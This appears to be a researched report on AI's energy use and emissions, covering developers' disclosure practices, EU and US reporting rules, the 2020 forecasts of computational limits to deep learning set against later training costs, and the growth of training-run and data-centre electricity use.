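Academic conferences took up part of the programme. Bender and colleagues mentioned SustaiNLP, an existing workshop on computationally efficient language processing. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main language conferences, now lists efficient methods among its subject areas. Since 2021, NeurIPS has had authors complete a checklist that includes a question about the computing resources they used.

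The research literature also grew. In a systematic review, Rojahn and Grum of the University of Potsdam found 6 relevant studies from 2019 and 24 from 2024. Those counts are probably low for the whole field, because the search centred on industrial uses of AI. Rojahn and Grum also found that researchers still had no common standard for measuring and reporting energy, carbon and water, so figures from different groups are often hard to compare.

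Papers about new models still rarely reported energy use or emissions. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 and sorted them by whether the developer had reported energy or emissions directly, had published enough for outsiders to estimate them, or had done neither. No developer reported directly before 2019. Direct reporting peaked in 2022 at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models again came with no usable information.

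Even when reporting peaked, nine in ten notable models came without an energy or emissions figure. Smaller projects did no better. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a field for emissions on its documentation pages. Only 2,422 of more than two million entries used the field, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), and fewer than 0.2% disclosed any environmental footprint. Some of the published values were wrong.

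### What companies disclose

Most people use models from a few companies, so what those companies disclose matters more than what the average developer does. Luccioni and colleagues looked at May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many language models. Models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the text, and models whose developers had directly reported energy or emissions handled 2%. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had such direct reporting.

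Wan and colleagues score large developers each year on 100 questions about their flagship models. Three questions ask whether the company has published the energy, carbon and water used in the final training run. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of this in 2025: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of that fall, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 570 to 760 MWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2e for its model. In 2025 it reported none of these, although it was still among the three highest scorers overall.

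Google is on the list because the index covers flagship models. It did publish an emissions figure for Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download, which Luccioni and colleagues give as 1,248 tonnes. Meta reported gross emissions of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that the net figure is effectively zero.

The same paper reports that companies' disclosures vary as of 2026. Google has published the energy use and emissions of a typical request to its Gemini apps. It also shows cloud customers the emissions from the services they use, but those figures exclude training. Amazon's cloud business released a similar customer tool in April 2026, but it doesn't give a figure for individual AI requests. Microsoft gives its customers no separate figure for AI.

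OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions by August 2026, when both were preparing to go public, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Older technology companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft publish company-wide emissions, but those totals include offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so nobody can work out a training run's footprint from them.

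### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act turned part of the reporting norm into a legal duty. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, they may work it out from the computation used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. The duty has applied since August 2025, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

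Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, developers must give the energy documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and those authorities must keep it confidential. The article requires developers to publish only a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the energy documentation requirement unless the model belongs to the most capable class, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

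The rules also don't specify how to measure energy use. The Commission can set a method for developers so that regulators can compare and verify their figures, but it was still consulting on this until 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The responses will also help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A separate draft in the European Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026) would rate data centres rather than models.

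Lawyers and commentators differ on what the duty covers. MLex's summary says it applies to both training and operation. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) interprets the Act as focusing on the computing used in development and largely neglecting inference, which often uses a significant part of a system's energy.

So far the Act has not made public documentation noticeably better. *MÖVE* (2026), an evaluation of language models for the German public sector, found computing and energy use poorly documented almost everywhere. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored only slightly higher overall than those that had not, mostly because of better documentation in other areas, such as licensing and intended use. Under the Act, developers report energy figures to regulators, so public documents can't show whether they are complying.

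In the United States, members of Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which would have started work on voluntary reporting standards. California has gone further with SB 253, a law that was due to take effect in November 2026. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two companies might classify the related emissions as part of their supply chain, which companies will not have to report until 2027. The law also requires only company totals, not figures for each model.

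### Why the norm had little hold on companies

Conferences can expect researchers to report their computing use when asked, because researchers need their papers accepted. Companies can release models without peer review, so reviewers can't require them to do the same. Luccioni and colleagues say disclosure fell after 2022, when developers turned to commercial products, and suggest that the launch of ChatGPT may have triggered the decline.

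Companies have good reason to hide the FLOP counts that *Green AI* asked for. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training computation are among the topics developers are most secretive about. Competitors who see a FLOP count get a good idea of how much a company spent and how large a model it built. They can learn almost as much from an energy figure by running the footprint formula backwards. Dividing GPT-3's 1,287 MWh by its PUE of 1.10 and then by 330 watts per chip gives about 3.5 million chip-hours, and multiplying by the speed of the chip gives the FLOP. Academic researchers lose very little by reporting these figures, because their methods are public anyway.

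Luccioni and colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates have made developers more reluctant to publish their own figures, because they expect the public to think badly of them. This secrecy then leads to more bad estimates. Luccioni and colleagues trace the widely quoted figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI.

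The difficulty of measuring emissions is a weaker excuse for not reporting them. An accountant at KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard way to measure the emissions from training, and without one the figures from different companies are hard to compare. But a company can publish its own total and explain what it includes. Morrison and colleagues did this in 2026, stage by stage, for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, and they offer it as evidence that such reporting is practical. They suggest that even a rough multiplier to account for development would be a significant improvement. AI21 Labs had already published its figures once, so an inability to measure doesn't explain why it didn't report them a year later.

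For a time it looked as if pressure would come from investors instead of reviewers. Funds with environmental or social aims took in about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by Raimonde and Maxwell. Boris Gamazaychikov, who worked on the audit of 754 models, told Axios in *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) that he now expects the pressure to come from corporate customers such as consumer brands.

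Better reporting would not by itself have held back the largest training runs. Meta, the large developer most open about its training emissions, kept building larger models while publishing the numbers. Its reported emissions rose from about 70 tonnes for OPT in 2022 to 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family in 2024. The second figure covers several models, but most of the rise came from growth in computation.

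## Who predicted that scaling would have to stop, and on what evidence?

Schwartz and colleagues left open whether larger models would eventually stop improving. In July 2020, four researchers at MIT, IBM and Yonsei University in Seoul tried to answer that question in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) by comparing the accuracy of published models with the computation they required. They concluded that progress by the current approach was fast becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

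Thompson and colleagues posted a revision of the paper under the same title in July 2022, with more models and new estimates. Most readers now find the revision, but people in 2020 and 2021 were arguing about the first version, so its figures are the ones to test.

### Why accuracy should take so much computation

Thompson and colleagues started with a theoretical argument that deep learning is bound to be expensive. It has four steps:

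- Deep networks usually have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, the best image-recognition system in 2020, had 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. If developers keep to this pattern, they have to enlarge the network whenever they add data.
- The computation for training is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples. If both grow in proportion to the number of examples, *n*, then computation grows as *n*².
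- For many common measures of error, statistical theory says that the error can fall no faster than 1/√*n*. Halving the error takes at least four times as many examples.
- Thompson and colleagues define performance as 1 divided by the error. The number of examples must then grow with the square of performance, and computation with the square of that.

*computation ∝ n² and n ∝ performance², so computation ∝ performance⁴*

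Under this rule, halving a model's error takes four times the data, four times the parameters and 16 times the computation. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times the computation.

A simulation in the 2020 paper shows why flexible models need so much data and computation. It compared a model that was given the relevant variables in advance with a flexible model that had to find them. To reach the same accuracy, the first needed 15 observations and the flexible model needed 1,500. Regularisation, which discourages a model from becoming needlessly complex, cut the flexible model's requirement to 175 observations but saved much less computation. The flexible model's advantage is that it can find patterns that no expert thought to include.

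The fourth power is a lower bound, and Thompson and colleagues called it a back-of-the-envelope estimate in 2022. It assumes that developers will keep adding parameters in step with data, a common practice that no theorem requires. Thompson's group also acknowledged that nobody yet understood the theory of deep learning well, so their forecast rests mainly on the record of real models.

### What the published models showed

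Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects, answering questions and translating. Their best data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that crowd workers had sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2020 the best model had an error rate of 11.5%, which is the share of test photographs for which its first guess was wrong.

They measured computation in two ways. The first was the number of operations needed to pass one image through the network. The second, which they called hardware burden, was the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. Most papers reported neither, so the researchers had only 51 ImageNet models for the first measure and 13 for the second.

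They then plotted error against computation on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means a power law, in which multiplying computation by a fixed amount always divides the error by a fixed amount. The slope for ImageNet was 0.11, so computation had grown with about the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 ≈ 9), with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes about 500 times the computation, compared with 16 times under the theoretical minimum. When they measured computation by hardware burden, the exponent was about 14. In the other fields, it ranged from 7.7 to 50.

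Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet results in that fit. The rest came from other differences between models, such as design and training method. When the researchers added the year of publication, to allow for better methods over time, the two together explained 55%, and the estimated dependence on computation stayed the same.

This is decent evidence that improving accuracy had come to require a lot of computation, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. Teams with the most computers often had the best engineers and the most data too, and a fit across published models cannot fully separate these effects. The hardware measure counts the computation chips could have done at full speed, so it can be several times too high for a run that uses its chips inefficiently, as GPT-3's did.

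Thompson and colleagues also had a reason to think that cost would start to matter. For decades, faster chips had supplied the extra computation. By one measure, hardware improved about 50,000-fold and neural networks grew in proportion, so the cost of running the largest ones stayed roughly level. Moving to GPUs then gave a speed-up of about 35 times by 2012. After that, most of the growth that OpenAI had measured came from running more machines for longer, which raises the cost almost as fast as the computation. In 2017 a leading image classifier trained on eight GPUs for just over ten days, and in 2020 another trained on 2,048 TPU cores for 11 days.

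### From 11.5% error to 5%

The researchers extended their fitted lines to lower error rates. For ImageNet they chose targets of 5% and 1%.

Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% multiplies performance by 11.5 ÷ 5 = 2.3. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" based its projection on the hardware measure, which grows as about the 14th power of performance, and 2.3¹⁴ is roughly 100,000. The fitted line put the best model of 2020 at about 10¹⁴ gigaflops (billions of operations), so a model with 5% error would need about 10¹⁹ gigaflops, or 10²⁸ FLOP. Using conversion rates from Strubell and colleagues' study, the paper estimated that this would cost about $10¹¹, or $100 billion, and emit about 10¹⁰ pounds of CO2e, or 4.5 million tonnes.

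The estimate depends heavily on the choice of measure. With the ninth power, the paper's best-known number, the same improvement takes about 1,800 times as much computation instead of 100,000 times.

The choice of curve matters even more. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential relation, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to performance, 0.87 for ImageNet. Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% raises performance from about 8.7 to 20, a difference of 11.3. That takes 13 tenfold increases in computation (11.3 ÷ 0.87), from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁷ gigaflops. The estimated cost is $10¹⁹, around 100,000 times the yearly output of the world economy.

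Both curves fit the same 13 models about equally well, with the power law explaining 45% of the variation and the exponential 48%. They diverge only outside the range of the data. Under the power law, a tenfold increase in computation always improves performance by about 17%, so the absolute gain grows as models improve, whereas under the exponential it stays at 0.87. At 5% error, the two projections differ by a factor of 100 million. The researchers could not determine from the data which was right, so they published both.

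### How the projection changed in two years

The 2022 revision repeated the exercise with newer models.

| | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| Best ImageNet error | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Fitted power, by operations | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Variation explained | 43% | 71% |
| Fitted power, by hardware | 14 | 10.8 |
| Extra computation to reach 5% | 100,000 times | 567 times |
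| Total for 5%, power law | 10²⁸ FLOP, $10¹¹ | 10²⁶ FLOP, $10⁹ |
| Total for 5%, exponential | 10³⁶ FLOP, $10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ FLOP, $10¹⁴ |

With more data, Thompson and colleagues found a tighter link between computation and accuracy, which strengthens their general point. But the estimated price of the 5% model fell a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $1 billion. Part of the fall came from a better starting point, since models had reached 9.0% with computation still in the same order of magnitude on the fitted lines. The rest came from the lower exponent on the hardware measure.

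The object-detection projection changed far more. In 2020 the researchers calculated that cutting the error on a benchmark called MS COCO to 30% would take 10³² FLOP and cost $10¹⁵. In 2022 they estimated 10²³ FLOP and $10⁶ for the same target, a billion times cheaper. The 2020 fit had an exponent of about 50, so high that a small change in slope moves the answer by many orders of magnitude. These projections were too unstable to show how much any particular result would cost.

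The revision also separated the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. Three years of algorithmic improvement helped about as much as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cut ImageNet error from 9% to 5% in about 12 years.

Thompson and colleagues also answered a critic when they revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) in 2022. A commenter in an Alignment Forum thread had harshly criticised the first version for ignoring earlier research on scaling. Much of that research measures how the error falls when a single family of models is trained at several sizes. Thompson and colleagues argued that this method can make scaling look too easy. If a family's small models are unusually bad, the improvement from small to large looks steep, though the large model may be no better than its rivals. Their example was NASNet,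 a family of image classifiers designed by automated search. Extending NASNet's own curve to the computation used by one of the largest vision models predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than anyone had achieved.

That is a fair criticism of single-family curves, and the same caution applies to extending any fitted curve beyond its data, including those in the 2020 paper.

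### What Thompson and colleagues forecast

The researchers offered the $100 billion figure as a measure of how much more efficient deep learning would have to become. They wrote that they did not expect anyone to carry out such runs, because the money, hardware and carbon emissions involved would be prohibitive.

Their forecast was conditional. If the relation between computation and accuracy stays as it is, reaching 5% error will take 10²⁸ FLOP. The absence of a run that large does not refute this forecast. A method that reaches 5% with less computation does not refute it either, because it changes that relation. An unconditional forecast, such as "no company will spend $100 million on a training run", is wrong as soon as one company does.

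They concluded from the conditional forecast that performance would stagnate as computation became a constraint, unless researchers found a way to improve it without more computing power. They reviewed the available ways to do this and thought none would help enough. Techniques for shrinking networks had cut computation by factors of 2 and 8 in the examples they cited, but many of these techniques reduced the computation needed for inference, not training. New kinds of hardware had yet to displace GPUs and TPUs. Automated searches for better network designs themselves required a lot of computation.

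They still saw room for better methods, because the fitted powers were far above the theoretical minimum of 4 and algorithms in other fields had improved quickly. At the fourth power, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take only 28 times the computation.

They did make one claim about timing in their conclusion, writing that computational limits would "soon be constraining for a range of applications". This is hard to score because they gave no date and named no applications. Two other forecasts from the period were more specific.

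### Forecasts with dates and prices

In 2021 the same four researchers published "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. They calculated that if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach 5% error on ImageNet by 2025. Training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. The article repeated the 2020 projections and added a year. AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a discussion among AI researchers, opened by summarizing the article as a warning that further cuts in error would have an unsustainably high cost.

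Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, had made a blunter prediction in July 2019. He said at a public event that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment, and that the problem was keeping him up at night (VentureBeat, 2019).

That December he told Wired that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year (Knight, 2019). He said an experiment might now cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He said the field was going to "hit the wall", and in many ways already had.

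Pesenti added that not every area had reached the limit of scaling, and he wanted researchers to get more out of the computing they had. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reported the interview less carefully, concluding that AI in its current form might be reaching its ceiling.

Pesenti was better placed than most to know what a large company would pay for. Unlike Thompson and colleagues, he named a price that he said no company would pay, which makes his prediction the easiest of the three to check.

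### What happened to ImageNet

The lowest ImageNet error in the 2022 revision was 9.0%, from Google's CoCa model. Published results through 2025 stayed well above 5%, and nobody spent $100 billion trying to reach that level.

The IEEE Spectrum projection held up on its own terms. Thompson and colleagues had said that deep learning could not reach the target by the current route at an acceptable price, and it did not reach it. But price was only part of the reason. By the 2022 estimate, the target needed about 10²⁶ FLOP and $1 billion. Developers have since carried out training runs with about that much computation, but for language models.

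By then a lower ImageNet error no longer meant much. The test requires sorting photographs into 1,000 fixed categories, with only one answer counted as correct for each, although many photographs show several objects. Researchers who rechecked the labels estimated that several per cent of the test images are mislabelled, so even a model that recognised every object correctly would have an error rate of several per cent, close to the 5% target. Beyond some point, a lower error partly measures how well a model reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

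Other image tests also had little room left for improvement. The 2022 revision lists a model that classified 99.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark.

Researchers had also started building more general models. CoCa was trained on images paired with text, and ImageNet was only one of the tests its developers used. ImageNet's fixed list of categories measured little of what such a model could do, since it could also describe pictures in words.

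### What training runs came to cost

Training costs exceeded Pesenti's limit about four years after he proposed it. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and it cost around $192 million to train, according to a Stanford estimate cited in International Business Times' *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets*. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the Grok 4 run in two ways. It multiplied the run's chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour, and it separately estimated how much value the chips lost during the run and added the cost of the power. Both methods gave $490 million, but they rely on the same uncertain count of chip-hours. The true cost would have to be about a fifth of the estimate or less to fall below $100 million.

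It is harder to judge whether any training run has cost $1 billion, because developers rarely publish their costs. According to Stanford figures reported by International Business Times, the cost of the most expensive runs has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs rose at that rate from Grok 4's, they would reach $1 billion within about a year.

Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year. At that pace, a single run that cost a few million dollars in 2019 would have cost trillions by 2025. Costs instead rose from $5 million in late 2019 to $490 million in mid-2025, or about 2.3-fold a year, close to the Stanford figure. Developers slowed the increase but still passed his limit, and progress did not stop.

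| Forecast | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | With current methods, 5% ImageNet error takes 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion | Nobody attempted it. Their own 2022 estimate was 100 times lower |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers improve performance without more computation, or progress stalls | Computation and performance both kept rising |
| IEEE Spectrum article, 2021 | Recent gains imply 5% error by 2025, at a prohibitive cost | Error stayed well above 5%, and developers moved to other goals |
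| Pesenti, 2019 | Costs cannot keep rising tenfold a year | Correct. They rose about 2.3 times a year |
| Pesenti, 2019 | No experiment will cost nine figures | Wrong by the end of 2023 |

### Why a fixed benchmark was a poor guide

To argue from diminishing returns that scaling must end, a forecaster has to show that each further gain takes much more computation and that the gain isn't worth the price. Thompson and colleagues had a good deal of evidence for the first claim, but for the second they had a list of very large numbers, which they judged prohibitive.

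That judgement was probably right for ImageNet. It is hard to think of a customer who would pay $100 billion, or even $1 billion, for a program that sorts photographs with 5% error instead of 9%. But the error rate on a fixed test has a floor, and improvements are worth less as models approach it. The error rate also doesn't measure any new abilities that the test does not cover.

Their choice of tasks made this more likely. Thompson and colleagues explained in 2022 that they analyzed only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers so that they could calculate error rates precisely. This was statistically sensible, but it excluded models that generate language or audio, the kind on which companies were about to spend the most.

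GPT-3 came out a few weeks before the first version of the paper. It had been trained only to predict the next word in a text, yet users found that it could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, took this as evidence in the essay *Scaling hypothesis* that simply making networks larger would keep producing new abilities. Gwern noted that GPT-3's error had fallen steadily with size, and that it had abilities nobody had predicted from that trend.

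The two sides largely agreed about the curves. Thompson and colleagues noted in 2022 that their results were broadly consistent with the power laws measured in language models, where each further reduction in error also takes many times more computation. Gwern was interested in what a model could do once its error had fallen a little further. A small improvement in predicting text can enable a model to follow an instruction it previously could not, and the benchmarks in the 2020 paper could not measure that.

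Neither side foresaw how much money companies would invest in scaling. Gwern, who expected scaling to work, thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach after GPT-3, let alone start an "arms race". How much a developer will spend on a training run depends on what it expects the model to earn, and in 2020 no one had sold a general-purpose language model to a mass market.

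The 2020 paper did contain a better precedent for what came next. Thompson and colleagues observed that weather forecasting and oil exploration had also depended on enormous growth in computing power. Returns diminished there too, but people who wanted better forecasts or oil surveys still paid for some of the largest computers in the world. The researchers cited these fields as a worrying example of where deep learning might end up.

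## Did AI's energy use grow or shrink after 2021?

Thompson and colleagues expected progress to stall unless researchers found methods that needed less computation. In 2022, David Patterson and nine co-authors from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that methods were already improving fast enough to reduce the environmental impact. They expected the footprint to level off and then fall before 2030. They cited the $100 billion projection in IEEE Spectrum as a worrying extrapolation based on overestimates.

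The paper's forecast was narrower than its title suggests. It covered only carbon emissions from training, not electricity use or inference. It also assumed that everyone who trains models would adopt four practices.

### Four ways to cut a run's footprint

| Practice | What the developer does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses a design that needs less computation for the same quality | 5 to 10 times |
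| Machine | Trains on chips built for machine learning | 2 to 5 times |
| Data centre | Rents space in an efficient cloud data centre | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Location | Picks a region with clean electricity | 5 to 10 times (carbon only) |

Multiplying the largest savings from the first three rows gives 10 × 5 × 2 = 100, the highest energy saving Patterson and colleagues claimed. A clean location can cut carbon by another factor of 10, for a total factor of 1,000. Multiplying the smallest savings gives factors of only 14 for energy and 70 for carbon.

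"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" takes as its main example a Transformer trained in 2017 on an Nvidia P100 graphics chip in an average company's own data centre. By 2021 Google had Primer, a design that matched the Transformer's quality and ran 4.2 times as fast. Google's TPU v4 chips used 13.7 times less energy than the P100, and its data centres saved a further factor of 1.4. Together these changes cut energy use by a factor of 83. Training in a region with mostly carbon-free electricity brought the total cut in emissions to a factor of 747.

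They also compared GPT-3 with GLaM, a Google language model from late 2021. GLaM has seven times as many parameters but uses only 8% of them for each piece of text. It scored higher than GPT-3, and its training used 2.8 times less energy and, at a data centre in Oklahoma, emitted about 14 times less carbon. Epoch AI puts GLaM's training at 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's, so the energy saving came from newer chips and better use of them.

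Both comparisons show that training a model of a given quality had come to take much less energy. Emissions would fall only if developers stopped at that quality or improved on it slowly.

### Google's steady share

Patterson and colleagues also added up the energy that machine learning used at Google during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time it was 10% to 15% of the company's total, although machine learning performed 70% to 80% of Google's floating-point operations. Accelerators use very little energy for each such operation. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one low-precision operation. More than half of the machine-learning energy went to inference.

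Machine learning's energy use was growing even though its share of Google's total was steady, because the total was growing. This weakens the researchers' argument that the steady share was a strong sign that AI's energy use was not "skyrocketing". Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh) in 2020, which puts machine learning at 1.5 to 2.3 TWh. The researchers also acknowledged that the share might have been stable because teams had fixed budgets, which encourage them to use computers efficiently. Budgets can change much faster than chip designs, and the last of the three weeks came a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

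### The precedent from 2010 to 2018

The optimists had a good precedent. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) counted equipment and how efficiently it ran, and found that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Several widely quoted extrapolations from the 2010s had claimed that data centres' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next.

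Over the same eight years, the number of *compute instances*, virtual computers that share physical servers, rose by 550%. One of the co-authors, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, listed what had absorbed the growth:

- Servers used about a quarter as much energy for the same computing.
- Each workload needed a fifth as many servers, because one machine could host more virtual ones. The number of physical servers rose by only 30%.
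- Storage drives used almost ten times less energy per terabyte.
- The average PUE fell by 25%.

Much of the improvement came from companies moving their work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres. Patterson and colleagues expected that move to continue because only 15% to 20% of the world's workloads had reached the cloud by 2021.

In the 2020 study, Koomey also warned that the remaining efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly level for only one more doubling of computing after 2018, and only if industry and governments kept pushing for them. Computing had doubled about every three years between 2010 and 2018. At that pace, the gains would have run out around 2021.

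AI also had less to gain than ordinary computing from moving to the cloud. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the main AI companies build in large, efficient data centres from the start. GPT-3 had already trained in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10, so even a data centre with no overhead would have saved only 9% of its energy.

### Power and energy per frontier run

Epoch AI has estimated the power drawn by more than 200 training runs. The largest known runs since 2020 include these:

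| Model | Published | Computation (FLOP) | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 |

Epoch AI's figure of 4.8 MW for GPT-3 is higher than the 3.6 MW calculated from Patterson's inputs, so it is safest to compare Epoch's figures with each other.

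The optimistic forecast looked reasonable when Patterson and colleagues published it. No frontier run in Epoch AI's table drew more power than GPT-3 until GPT-4 appeared almost three years later. PaLM took eight times as much computation as GPT-3 and drew less than half the power. GPT-4 raised the record fourfold, and Grok 3 raised it almost sixfold again. Epoch AI estimates that power grew by a factor of 2.1 a year across 45 frontier models since 2010 (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.2). Most of the increase came from using more chips, because the power of each chip rose by only a few per cent a year.

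Training energy rose faster than power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, roughly 240 times GPT-3's 1,287 MWh. Epoch AI started from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, doubled it to cover other equipment such as network switches, added 20% for cooling and power losses, and took three-quarters of the total because chips rarely run at their maximum. Even if the count of chip-hours is wrong by a factor of two, Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much energy as GPT-3.

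Public estimates for individual training runs become scarce after mid-2025. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and still shows the record at about 20 times GPT-3's power, the level that Grok 3 reached. This is not good evidence of a new plateau, because the chart covers only runs that outsiders can estimate, and most leading developers now publish little about theirs. Data centres, which are visible by satellite, kept getting bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

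### Why efficiency did not keep up

The growth in a run's energy and power follows from three rates:

*growth in energy = growth in computation ÷ growth in efficiency*

*growth in power = growth in energy ÷ growth in the length of the run*

Epoch AI found that the computation used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while leading chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computation grew 4.5-fold, energy per run grew about 3.2-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 1.4). Runs also became 26% to 50% longer each year, which spread that energy over more time. Dividing 3.2 by 1.38, the middle of that range, gives power growth of about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly.

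Training Grok 4 used 240 times as much energy as training GPT-3. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3, so each operation used between a seventh and a sixth as much energy as in 2020. That is an improvement of about 45% a year, but keeping the energy per run level would have required a four- to fivefold improvement every year. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, they take about four and a half years to offset a single year's growth in computation.

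Over a decade, computation grows far more than efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that in ten years, chips became 12 times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic (storing numbers with fewer digits, so that each operation takes less work) saved a factor of 8, and longer runs reduced power by a factor of 4. Together, these cut the power needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of 384. At fourfold growth a year, computation rises about a millionfold in the same time.

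Developers can make some of the savings from Patterson's four practices only once. Moving to a clean region cuts carbon when the developer moves, and a data center's PUE cannot fall below 1. Better chips and model designs can keep delivering savings, but developers used those savings to train more capable models. Epoch AI notes that computation has kept growing alongside improvements in algorithms. The fourfold annual growth therefore already reflects the adoption of more efficient methods.

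A cleaner location alone would not have made the forecast correct, though its condition was arguably never met. xAI, for example, trained Grok 4 mainly on gas power. At the 0.088 kg per kWh of GLaM's Oklahoma data centre, Grok 4's 310 GWh would still have emitted about 27,000 tonnes, nearly 50 times GPT-3's 552 tonnes. Better chips and model design would have had to cut emissions nearly 50-fold more to match GPT-3's footprint.

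### The total for all data centres

Total energy use grew along with that of individual runs, unlike in the 2010s, when computing grew but its total energy use stayed flat. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%, while worldwide electricity use grew only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

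The 17% rise amounts to about 70 TWh in one year. A 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues found an increase of 11 TWh over the eight years to 2018. The IEA and the study may not count exactly the same buildings, but a difference in scope could not plausibly explain a sixfold gap.

Electricity use by American data centres has also grown rapidly since the plateau. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that these data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Other analysts' estimates for 2017 are mostly around 60 to 80 TWh. Smith and co-author Arman Shehabi, both of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also co-wrote the 2020 study that found the plateau.

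Conventional servers also contributed to the growth in American data centres' electricity use, though each AI server draws far more power. The number of servers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, when only 4.2 million had accelerators. Meanwhile, the average PUE improved from 1.55 to 1.45, which cut the energy needed for the same computing by about 6%.

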